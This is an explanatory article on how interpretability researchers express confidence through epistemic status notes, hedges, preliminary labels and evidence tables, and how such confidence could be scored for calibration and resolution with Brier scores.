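# Epistemic status notes and the calibration of claims in interpretability posts and papers

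## What are epistemic status notes, hedges and calibration?

An epistemic status note is a short statement, usually at the top of a blog or forum post, in which the author says how confident they are in the post, why, or how much work went into it. These notes are common in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because researchers in the field publish much of their work on forums and company websites. Researchers who write for academic conferences instead express doubt through a limitations section and through hedges, which are words such as "may" and "suggests" that weaken a claim. Calibration is how closely the confidence expressed in either way matches what later happens. No known study has measured this directly for interpretability claims, so the evidence comes from studies of wording, histories of particular claims, scored forecasts and replication research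 in other fields.

### What interpretability researchers study

Engineers design the process that trains a modern AI system rather than writing the rules it follows, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms the trained network uses. Interpretability researchers try to recover those mechanisms. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide one common method into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. They warn against treating a description as a conclusion before it has passed a test.

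Researchers usually look first for a feature, which is a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that they take to represent a concept. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the example of a curve detector in an image model, which responds to pictures containing a curve. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers think performs a task, such as combining curve detectors into a detector for a more complex shape. The field relies on both ideas, but Sharkey and colleagues concede that it still has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

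Four tools come up again and again in the claims that researchers publish:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. One SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million dictionary entries, and when its rewritten activity replaced the original, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.
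- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from internal activity, for example whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is there, which is weaker than showing that the network uses it.
- In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of the activity on one input with activity from another and watches the output. One might copy a layer's activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and see whether the answer flips from Rome to Paris.
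- A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activity in order to change behaviour; adding a direction linked to refusal, for instance, can make a chatbot turn down a harmless request.

### Where the work appears

Interpretability has two publishing traditions. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace them to two groups of researchers who for some years knew little of each other's work. (Both have earlier papers in the academic group, so theirs is a history told from one side.)

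The older group works in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. By 2016, its members were publishing analyses of neural networks that process language. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, added an interpretability track to its conference. The group works within the ordinary academic system, with referees, deadlines and a fixed format.

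The younger group calls its work mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image models that OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of those researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic and started a successor, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes long technical reports outside any journal. In 2021 the thread's focus moved from images to language, where NLP researchers had a head start of several years. Many of the people who then joined the movement came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether. They often joined because of the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence and that understanding it would reduce the danger. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs,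 forums and chat servers and at invite-only workshops. Some even opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

Their main forum is the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and shares its software and database with LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site. According to the forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, only some 50 to 100 members could post without review. Everyone else had to submit work for approval, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member promoted it. The FAQ is less strict about content. It welcomes any thought that one would raise with a colleague in the lab, and it replaces peer review with immediate publication followed by readers' votes. It lists DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, among the forum's member organisations, and that company's interpretability team posts research updates there.

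Publishing quickly can leave readers without an expert review. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026), a post about a new peer-reviewed journal for this community, describes the feedback on preprints, lab reports and forum posts as extremely uneven. It says that a few pieces get deep scrutiny, but that expert review is often missing for all but the most popular. Referees have a chance to object to the wording of a conference paper before it reaches readers, but when a post goes up, the author's own account of its weak points may be the only assessment a reader has.

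When the two groups met, around 2023, the NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Since then the groups have partly merged. Many NLP researchers now call their work "mechanistic", and mechanistic researchers submit to general machine-learning conferences, though less to the specialist language tracks. This makes posts and papers harder to compare, since the same people write both and a result may appear first as one and later as the other. The work is also hard to count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found just 24 papers when they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025, partly because such databases do not list forum posts.

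### Four ways to express doubt

Interpretability authors have four main ways to tell readers to be careful. Suppose an author claims that a single feature makes a small chat model refuse dangerous requests.

| Device | How the author might word it |
|---|---|
| Epistemic status note | "Epistemic status: about 75% confident that this feature drives refusals. Two weeks of work on one model; nobody outside the team has checked it." |
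| Preliminary label | "This is an interim report. Some of it will probably change." |
| Open-questions list | "We have not tried larger models. We do not know whether the model can refuse when this feature is off." |
| Hedged sentence | "Our results suggest that this feature may contribute to refusals." |

The status note in the table is more detailed than most. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with similar customs, takes its definition from Urban Dictionary: a disclaimer about the author's confidence, the reputation they would stake on the post, and the tests the thesis has passed. It recommends listing biases, qualifications, hours of effort, outside feedback and the main reasons for the belief. Real notes vary widely. The explainer's examples include "Pretty confident. But also, enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", a note that reports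 about five hours spent on the original work and three on editing, and one that reads only "Divine revelation". Hours of effort are useful to know, but readers can't check them against outcomes as they could a stated probability of 75%. Most notes also cover a whole post, which may contain a dozen claims of very different strength. For long posts, the explainer suggests separate notes on the sections.

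A preliminary label is even less precise, because it applies the same caution to every result it covers. An open-questions list is more specific. Readers can learn from the one in the table where the claim is most likely to fail (on larger models, or with the feature off), but not how likely the author thinks that is.

Hedges qualify individual statements. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005), a study of 240 research articles from eight disciplines, defines them as devices like "possible", "might" and "perhaps" that writers use to withhold full commitment to a statement. Boosters, such as "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate", express certainty. Neither is a reliable measure of a writer's confidence, because writers also use them for other reasons. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) gives three reasons to hedge: to state exactly how much is known, to limit the damage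 if the claim is later shown to be wrong, and to show respect for readers who have yet to be persuaded. Hyland adds that it is often impossible to tell which motive lies behind a given sentence. Hedging also varies by discipline. Across 56 articles, he counted 20 hedges per 1,000 words in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Writers may also use boosters when they are unsure. One sociologist told Hyland of building "a façade of authority" and of wanting to stand behind a claim "even when I'm uncertain".

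The hedged sentence in the table lowers the author's commitment and also replaces the claim with a smaller one. If the feature turns out to be a minor influence, "may contribute to refusals" would still be true, while "drives refusals" would be false. So most of the claims in a heavily hedged paper could hold up just because the paper asserted little.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, distinguishes between how well the evidence supports a claim, how strongly the author words it, and how widely other researchers accept it. Hedges and boosters are part of the wording, and they help a reader only to the extent that the wording matches the evidence. Acceptance is a poor check on whether it does, because a claim can become popular before anyone has tested it.

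### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Weather forecasters have faced a simpler version of this problem for decades, and the standard measures of calibration come largely from them. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, call a forecaster calibrated if the observed frequencies match the stated probabilities. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is about 80%. The same test applies to an author's claims once someone has decided what counts as a claim surviving later work, which is itself a problem.

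The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from the outcomes. It is the mean of (*p* − *o*)² over all the claims, where *p* is the probability the author gave a claim and *o* is 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. An author who gives every claim a probability of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

Suppose an author publishes ten claims with 80% confidence in each, and seven turn out to be true. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each true claim and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each false one. The Brier score is the average of these errors, (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.22.

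This author looks a little overconfident, but ten claims are too few to show it. If the claims are independent, a calibrated author who gives each of ten claims an 80% probability will still see seven or fewer hold up about one time in three. Calibration can be hard to judge even from a much longer record. The usual method sorts forecasts into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compares each bin with what happened. When Dimitriadis and colleagues did this with daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, switching between nine, ten and eleven bins gave drastically different pictures of the same forecasts. An interpretability researcher would have to put probabilities on about ninety claims to have that much data.

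Calibration is also only part of what a reader wants. The other part is resolution: how well the stated confidence separates the claims that survive from those that do not. The Brier score contains both, as the decomposition in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to measuring people's insight into their own judgements, makes explicit:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

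Outcome variance depends only on the share of claims that survive, so nothing the author writes in a note can change it. If seven in ten survive, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Calibration error is calculated by grouping the claims by stated probability and averaging, over all the claims, the squared gap between that probability and the group's actual survival rate. Here there is one group, so the error is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's survival rate and the overall rate, which is zero when there is only one group. The sum is 0.21 + 0.01 − 0 = 0.22, as before.

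Other authors could have published the same ten claims, with the same seven survivors, and attached different confidence to them:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 0.010 | 0 | 0.220 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 90% on six, which all survive; 30% on four, of which one survives | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
| 60% on the seven that survive; 40% on the three that fail | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.160 |

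The author who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores only slightly better than the one who says 80%. The author who uses 60% and 40% is far too cautious and has the worst calibration in the table, but scores better than both because every true claim gets 60% and every false one gets 40%. A reader who noticed this pattern could trust every claim marked 60%.

An author who labels all ten results "preliminary" instead of "70%", meaning that roughly three of them will fail, is being honest. The label warns readers not to treat the batch as settled, but it doesn't help someone decide which result to spend a month building on. They would have to choose at random, and would pick a bad one about three times in ten. With the 90%/30% author's notes, they could safely choose one of the six results marked 90%.

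A label can have resolution only if its use varies. If one team marks everything "interim" and another marks nothing, comparing their records may show which team's work holds up better, but careful and careless teams differ in much besides their labels. A cleaner test is to check whether the results a single author flagged as shaky failed more often than the ones that author did not flag.

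## What do the notes on Alignment Forum interpretability posts say?

Status notes are older than the Alignment Forum, and the earliest ones served a different purpose from most of today's. In *Epistemic State*, the blogger muflax (2011) explained that he marked each page to show whether he still believed it. He had changed his mind about some old texts and didn't want to delete them, but he worried that readers would think he still endorsed them. He could revise a marker long after writing the page, whereas the notes on interpretability posts mostly record what the author thought at the time of publication.

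### From fixed words to free text

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, says he stole the idea from muflax. He replaced the belief markers with eight words of estimated probability: "certain", "highly likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely", "highly unlikely", "remote" and "impossible". He took them, with one change, from a list based on the vocabulary of US intelligence analysts. A separate tag on each page gives its state of completion, from "notes" to "finished", so a reader can tell a rough page from a doubtful one. Gwern still uses the confidence tag for either how well supported an essay is or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. These can differ, because an idea can be probable for reasons the essay doesn't give.

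The tag also replaces hedges in the text. In *Style Guide*, Gwern asks for unhedged prose on his site and reserves the eight estimative words for probabilities. In *Belief*, Rice adopted the same words for another personal site.

The convention then reached a much larger audience through Scott Alexander, who wrote his notes as free text on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The evidence for this is a comment by a LessWrong user, quanticle, on *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (Raemon, 2018). According to quanticle, Alexander took the idea from Gwern and used it mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts, and other writers then took the free form as permission to be witty. Free text can still be exact, though. On his regular posts of links, Alexander warned that commenters would on average find two or three links in each to be wrong or misleading, which readers could check by counting.

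### The 2018 proposal

Raemon, one of the people who run LessWrong, proposed making the epistemic status note an official field in the form that authors fill in when they post. Authors would choose one of three labels or leave the field empty, and could add a comment in their own words. "Exploratory" was for brainstorming, "My Best Guess" for ideas the author thought were good and ready for serious criticism, and "Authoritative" for strong claims backed by evidence that readers could inspect. In a note on the proposal, Raemon described it as his best guess after talking to two or three people.

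Quanticle supported the plan only if the categories came first, with any free text limited to about 140 characters. Fixed categories would let readers compare posts and let software filter them, whereas quanticle ignored most existing notes because they told readers more about the author's wit than about the post. Another user, Said Achmiz, objected that free text relies on shared cultural background, which he often lacked despite years of reading the site. Adam Zerner disagreed. To him even the one-word status "Casual" was informative, because it suggested that the author had done little research and was only moderately confident. Vladimir Nesov compared fixed categories to a multiple-choice test in which every option is slightly wrong. Quanticle replied that lost nuance is a cost to the writer but a benefit to the reader. (Rice describes the same trade-off: simple labels make the process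 standard but may not be precise enough.)

For anyone who wants to test the notes, quanticle's argument is stronger. None of the four options is a probability, so they could not have shown whether authors were calibrated. They could have shown resolution, because a researcher could have checked across hundreds of authors whether "Authoritative" posts held up more often than "Exploratory" ones. Authors who had to pick an ill-fitting category, which was Nesov's point, would have added noise and made this comparison less useful. When one user asked whether Raemon had tried the labels on a sample of existing posts, Raemon said he had not.

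Raemon also mentioned a separate idea of letting authors mark individual claims and attach probabilities to them, with readers able to add their own. He thought explicit confidence belonged there rather than in the status field. This would have come much closer to producing a record that someone could score. Interpretability authors still write their notes as free text.

### What the authors report

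Status notes are free text, so authors decide what to use them for, and their answers differ. In a comment on Raemon's proposal, a user called Pattern listed half a dozen uses, including describing the author's expertise or the state of the science, giving legal disclaimers and instructing the reader. In a later LessWrong exchange, one user argued that a status note gives the reasons for the author's confidence rather than how confident the author is. The other user checked the twelve examples in the Effective Altruism Forum's explainer and found some mention of confidence in ten. Both agreed that none of the examples gave a probability.

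To judge calibration, it helps to separate four kinds of information in a note: how strongly the author believes the claim, the grounds for believing it, how much work went into it, and what checks other people have made. The posts below, from 2022 to 2026, were chosen as examples, so they can't show how common each kind is. Some have a formal status line, and others give this information in their opening sentences or next to a particular result.

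**Degree of belief.** The clearest number is in a 2026 post that gives one of its claims roughly a 40% chance of surviving the next adversarial test. The post is about small networks trained on seven kinds of data, from Othello games to web server logs. The author hypothesized that a network keeps a piece of information in its internal activity only if it needs that information to predict what comes next. Before training the networks for two of the seven, the author published predictions with a numerical threshold. One was that a network trained on routes through mazes would not retain the starting square, so a probe would read it at most 0.10 more accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one. The gap was 0.15, and a similar prediction about the server logs also failed. The 40% applies to the weaker claim the author then fell back on, that networks carry some early inputs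 forward whether or not they are useful.

Someone could score this forecast, but only after such a test has been run. The squared error would be (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if the claim fails and (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if it survives. People may disagree about which tests count as adversarial.

Most statements of belief in these notes use words rather than numbers. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reported that a network trained on Othello moves represents the board in a form that a linear probe can read. He described his confidence in the main results as "hot damn, check out this graph", and thought he had probably made mistakes in some of the details. A later reader could test the note's resolution by checking whether the main results proved correct more often than the details, but couldn't test its calibration, because the phrase doesn't correspond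 to a specific percentage.

Peli and Alex went further and graded each claim. They studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes headed for the corner instead. They were very confident that two distances influenced its choice: the number of steps to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. They had only weak evidence for a third, the straight-line distance from the agent to the cheese, and marked it "low confidence", explaining that in a second batch of 10,000 runs their statistical model predicted the agent's behaviour just as well without it.

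The wider project on this agent also produced forecasts. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout explained that each member of his team had recorded predictions as the work went on, to guard against hindsight bias, and he invited readers to record their own before seeing the results. In a comment thread about the work, one participant offered even odds that another agent, DreamerV3, would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time, and about 20% that it would do so more than 99% of the time. Unlike the claims in most status notes, both forecasts could be settled by a training run.

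Many authors describe their qualifications instead of their confidence. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that he believed he was well versed in the subject. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, which is partly a reply to him, admits that its author is not very versed in the history of the debate. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp*, another critical essay, describes its author as a "concerned layman", a software engineer who works outside machine learning.

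Charbel-Raphaël also wrote that he had deliberately made his claims too strong so that people would argue with specific points. This matters more to a reader than his expertise, because it means the wording of the post isn't a reliable guide to his beliefs. He doesn't say in the note how much to discount any particular claim.

**Effort.** Nanda spent about 20 hours, or two and a half days, on the core Othello results, as an experiment in doing research quickly. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* opens with "A quick experiment". It reports that a linear formula applied to a small language model's internal activity could estimate how strongly the model had favoured the word that actually came next.

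Labels like the one in the title of Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* mark work as unfinished, again without stating how confident the researchers are in it. Conmy and Nanda published a result on steering vectors in a series of Google DeepMind "snippets", under a notice that the work in the series had not met the team's bar for a full paper.

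**Checking by others.** Authors often thank people for feedback but rarely explain what those people checked. Charbel-Raphaël thanked 14 people by name. One was Neel Nanda, whose list of reasons for doing interpretability was the post's original target, so the thanks can hardly mean that he agreed. A newer problem appears in the 2026 post on seven kinds of data, which disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had done much of the implementation, including the data pipelines and probe scripts. Readers can use this to decide where to look for mistakes, but not to judge how likely they are.

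Only one of the four kinds of note, a degree of belief, can be scored for calibration. A statement about hours of effort, a job title or a list of commenters is true or false whether or not the claim holds up. A researcher could check across many posts whether claims from longer projects hold up more often. The result might be very useful to readers, but it would not show that the authors were well calibrated. Verbal degrees of belief also have to be converted to probabilities before they can be scored, and the choice of number affects the result. The same author can look overconfident if "confident" is taken to mean 95% and cautious if it is taken to mean 75%.

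### A weekend experiment and a joke

Stefan Heimersheim's comparison of SAEs with a much simpler method shows the uses and limits of a good note. SAEs account for most of the variation in a network's internal activity, and Heimersheim at first took this as fairly solid evidence that the activity is built from separate features. He wondered whether the SAEs were merely exploiting clusters in the data, so he compared them with k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into groups and replaces each point with the centre of its group. If k-means did as well as an SAE, the SAE's success would be little evidence of separate features.

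His status note combined three of the four kinds. He wrote that this was a weekend experiment, that he had taken decent care to check the code for silly mistakes, and that the results had not been vetted to the standard of a full post or paper. He gave no probability. In the first version, k-means explained up to 90% of the variation in a small language model, and only SAEs that used more than 100 features at a time could match it.

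Readers soon found problems. One got only 60% when trying to reproduce the result, and attributed part of the gap to a missing step in the calculation, but that step turned out to matter little. The serious error was that Heimersheim had compared his k-means scores with SAE scores that used a different definition of "explained variance". After correction, k-means explained between 72% and 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. He concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs, credited the readers who found the errors, and kept the old text and figures in a comment.

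In the status note at the top, Heimersheim fairly warned readers to be careful with everything, but his caveat further down was more useful because it identified which comparison to check. He wrote there that he hoped the two sets of numbers were comparable, though he might be "comparing apples to oranges", which is almost exactly what had happened. Later in the discussion he reported that k-means did about as well on random data, and added that he hadn't checked that code at all and nobody should trust the result. Anyone who scored only the note at the top would miss both of these later warnings.

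At the other extreme is an April Fools' post on supposedly random SAE features, which gave its epistemic status as "self-evident" and called the features "clearly highly researcher-independent". One supposedly responded to events that *The Simpsons* had predicted, though the post noted that one of the feature's top examples, first contact with aliens in 2025, had neither appeared in the show nor happened yet. Another feature's varying activation strength, converted to Morse code, spelled "let me out of the box". The joke is about how researchers often name a feature, by looking at the passages that activate it most. Someone who looks for long enough, adjusting the display along the way, may find a pattern in anything.

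"Self-evident" also shows why sorting notes by their wording is risky. Taken literally, it expresses the strongest degree of belief in any of these posts. Regular readers would see at once that it wasn't meant literally, but a newcomer might not, and a keyword search might misclassify it. Achmiz made this complaint about free text in 2018.

### What the notes do to what gets published

Notes also affect which posts get published. Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, says she began using them to publish half-baked ideas that she would otherwise have kept to herself. Some years earlier, she had written an essay arguing that totalitarian government might make sense in a very small state such as Singapore. She could argue the opposite view equally well, so she left the essay in a folder. When she later described it to a friend, she noticed that she was comfortable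 sharing the idea as long as she could say how unsure she was, and realised she could do the same on her blog.

Rice similarly says that publishing something normally implies that the author believes it, and that a belief tag cancels that implication. Rice finds the tags most useful for material that seems interesting but hasn't had much work, and argues that readers benefit if more of it is published, because even poor posts sometimes contain valuable ideas.

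If other authors behave this way, notes lower the average reliability of published claims, even when every note is honest. Suppose a group of perfectly calibrated authors has drafted 100 claims and is 90% confident in 40 of them and 50% confident in the other 60. They would publish only the first 40 without notes, but all 100 with notes.

| | Claims published | Hold up | Fail | Share that holds up |
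|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| With notes | 100 | 66 | 34 | 66% |

The average falls by 24 percentage points, but no claim has become less likely to be true. Readers who use the notes can stick to the 40 stronger claims and lose nothing, or explore the other 60 knowing that half are wrong. Those who ignore the notes and still trust every claim at 90% are worse off, because a third of the claims they read are now false. The journalist Ezra Klein suspects that a status note may even make some readers more trusting.

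The Brier score also gets worse, rising from 0.09 for the 40 claims alone to 0.186 for all 100. Calibration is equally good in both cases, but claims at 50% are harder to predict than claims at 90%. A forum that publishes speculative claims will therefore have a worse survival rate and Brier score than a conference that rejects them, even if its authors are perfectly calibrated.

Notes may also encourage authors to publish sooner. Zuegel says that stating her effort lets her publish less polished work, which she thinks is worthwhile because further editing brings diminishing returns. In research, however, an author who publishes sooner may skip tests rather than editing. If skipping a final round of tests lowered confidence in the 40 stronger claims to 75%, ten of them would fail instead of four, and the share of all 100 claims that held up would drop to 60%. An honest note would report the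 75%, but somebody else would have to find the extra errors. Heimersheim's readers did this for him, but posts that attract less attention may get no such help.

The same habits complicate any comparison between posts with and without notes. If authors mainly add notes to their shakiest work, as quanticle says Alexander did, posts with notes should fail more often, which would suggest that the notes are informative. But a missing note may mean either that the author was sure of the result or only that the author never writes notes, and a reader has to know the author's other posts to tell which.

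## How do AI labs label preliminary results and list open questions?

A missing epistemic status note is easier to interpret when an organisation has a fixed policy on such notes. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes both full papers and short reports, called Circuits Updates, on the Transformer Circuits Thread. It opens the short reports with a standard notice. Google DeepMind's team has a similar series.

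### Anthropic's lab-meeting notice

In the notice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the team explains that some items are early work it expects to say more about, and that others are minor points it will probably never turn into a paper. It asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share in a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The notice goes back at least to *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, and the June 2026 issue has the same wording. Across eight issues from those three years, the only difference is a slightly longer opening, "In these monthly updates", in the September 2025 issue.

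The notice applies equally to every item, so readers can't use it to tell which items are more preliminary than others. It does distinguish the series from the team's papers, but less sharply than one might expect, because the papers are cautious too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a full paper about SAEs trained on the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet, describes its own research as "very preliminary". One item in the June 2026 issue summarised a full paper but came under the same notice as everything else.

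Labs soon changed their views on some preliminary results. Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* described "ghost grads", a fix for dictionary entries in an SAE that never become active, and reported that it worked "significantly better" than the team's previous method of resetting the dead entries. The team later added a note above the item saying that its views had changed and pointing to the March issue. When Google DeepMind tried to replicate the result that spring, ghost grads did worse than resetting and became competitive only after a modification.

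The same January issue included a list of features from a small language model. The team said its confidence in the feature descriptions was "moderate", lower than for the features in an earlier paper, and compared the descriptions to a biologist's field notes. Going by the wording of the two items, a reader would have trusted ghost grads more.

In the May 2023 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team reported on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from earlier words to the current one. Small models with more patterns to learn than heads spread each pattern over several heads, which the team called attention head superposition. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained how this worked in a simpler model with two heads. Roughly, one head makes the prediction and the other cancels it unless the right earlier word is present. The team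 was no longer certain that "superposition" was the best description. But another item from the May issue, about interference between a network's connections, became central to the team's work two years later, although Chris Olah had called it "just preliminary thinking".

These few cases came to light because the team published its own corrections. They show that readers couldn't use the shared notice to tell confident items from tentative ones, but they can't show that confident items fail more often.

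### DeepMind's snippets

Google DeepMind modelled its series on Anthropic's and borrowed the comparison with a lab meeting. Its April 2024 "snippets" were a mix of first steps in larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results, and included Conmy and Nanda's result on steering vectors. The team wrote that it would not stake its reputation on this work, which did not yet meet its standard for a paper.

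The team also said it expected to be wrong about at least some of the results. This forecast is honest but not very informative. There were seven snippets, and a team that was 90% confident in each of seven independent results should expect a roughly even chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

The team also promised to state its confidence in each result where possible and to give the evidence, which was more useful than the lab-meeting comparison. On ghost grads, it saw no compelling reason to switch but thought further improvement was possible. It found that SAE features sometimes made better steering vectors than the existing method, but in other cases it struggled to get this to work. It found language models helpful on the whole for labeling features, but warned of systematic biases. After several failed attempts to build a simple test model for SAEs, it concluded that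 one of the steps might be very difficult. None of these statements is a probability, but they differ enough for a reader to rank the snippets, which a reader couldn't do from the lab-meeting comparison alone.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a second set in March 2025. They described it as work that was not a good fit for a paper, which concerns format more than quality. They again graded their evidence, writing that their main experiment was disheartening but would not have been enough to change the team's direction without similar results from other groups. When a commenter questioned a new training method in the same post, one of the researchers replied that they were offering it as an interesting idea and were not confident that it was better.

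In this set, the team also announced that it was moving away from research on SAEs, which was probably the most consequential news in either collection. A reader who skipped anything below the standard of a paper would have missed it.

### A table of evidence

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, expressed doubt more precisely than either series. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and the model later reaches "Marie", the head finds the word that followed the first "Marie" and makes the model more likely to predict "Curie".

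The hypothesis was that heads like this, including some that match similar words rather than identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, which the researchers measured as the difference between its average error at the 50th token (a word or part of a word) and at the 500th.

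"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" splits its hypothesis into six versions. They differ in whether induction heads contribute some or most of in-context learning, and in whether the claim covers small models made only of attention heads, small models that also have MLPs (the other main kind of layer), or large models. In a table, the paper grades the evidence for each version as strong or medium and labels it causal or correlational.

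The researchers found causal evidence in two experiments. When they disabled induction heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. When they changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the jump in in-context learning shifted to the same point. They also found correlational evidence. Across dozens of models, the heads and most of the in-context learning appeared in the same short stretch of training, which could happen if both had some other cause.

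"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades the evidence for two claims, that induction heads account for some of in-context learning and that they account for the majority of it. For small attention-only models, it grades the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, the evidence for "some" is still strong and causal, but the evidence for "majority" is causal and only medium in strength. For large models, the evidence for both is medium. It is purely correlational for "majority" and partly mechanistic for "some", meaning that it draws on an account of how the heads work.

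The grades follow the expected order. The claim that the heads account for a majority of in-context learning can't be safer than the claim that they account for some of it, because the first implies the second. Researchers can also analyze small models more thoroughly than large ones. The riskiest version is therefore "majority" in large models, which is the hypothesis in the paper's abstract. The abstract hedges it with "might" and "preliminary and indirect evidence", but only the table shows that readers can rely much more heavily on the small-model versions.

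Olsson and colleagues gave a table of the same kind for each of their six arguments, and built the summary table from the strongest grade in each cell. For the argument that induction heads and in-context learning appear together, all six grades are "medium, correlational". The separate tables let a reader who finds a flaw in one argument work out which versions of the claim it weakens. For example, if the experiments that disabled heads were faulty, the small-model versions would lose support, but support for the large-model versions would hardly change.

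Later evidence against the claim has concerned its least supported version. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that a different kind of head was mainly responsible when models learned a task from a few examples, especially in larger models. This doesn't directly refute the claim, because Olsson and colleagues deliberately measured improvement over a whole text instead of learning from examples.

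These grades, like the labels Raemon proposed for LessWrong, could be tested for resolution but not for calibration. Testing resolution would require many papers with tables like this one, because this table has only six overlapping versions of one claim.

### Two lists from 2024

In 2024, Anthropic published two lists of open questions, which readers can treat as forecasts of where its results might fail. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, from May, ends with eight limitations. In the July *Circuits Updates*, Olah named "The Next Five Hurdles" to understanding neural networks: missing features, cross-layer superposition, attention superposition, interference weights, and the problem of zooming out from small parts to the whole network. All five were already in the May list in some form.

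The May list opens with limitations that Templeton and colleagues called superficial. They had trained their SAEs on ordinary text, with no images and none of the formatted conversations that Claude learns from in its final training. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested the effect of missing chat data by giving SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model additional training on the model's own conversations. The SAEs became better at detecting harmful requests but still did worse than a linear probe. "Superficial" was a fair description, because the additional training partly fixed the problem but left a larger one.

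Shrinkage, the systematic underestimation by SAEs of how active a feature is, was also fixable. It occurs because the standard training method penalises large feature activations, and Templeton and colleagues thought it did significant harm. By 2025 the DeepMind team was using JumpReLU, which replaces the penalty with a threshold that a feature must exceed to count as active. This avoids the shrinkage, but some features in the new SAEs were active on a large share of inputs, and the team was looking for ways to remove them.

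The other six items have lasted longer. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no principled way to evaluate an SAE, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, which are only stand-ins for interpretability. In 2025, Smith and colleagues gave the lack of a "ground truth" as a reason for testing SAEs on practical tasks. The problem remained in June 2026, when Anthropic compared a new SAE, which summarises a whole turn of a conversation, with the usual kind, which analyses one token at a time. Which SAE did better depended on the test. A language model could pick out the right turn from ten 95% of the time with the token-level features, against 74% with the new ones. But when asked which set gave the more complete description, it preferred the new features 77% of the time.

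Templeton and colleagues guessed that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding the rest with current methods would take far more computing power than training Claude had. In July, Olah gave the example that their SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about individual coffee shops and street corners. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features. In 2025, one of the DeepMind researchers listed missing features among the problems that had turned the team against SAEs. It can be hard to confirm that a particular feature is missing. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether their SAEs had missed a feature for harmful intent or whether Gemma had no single concept of it.

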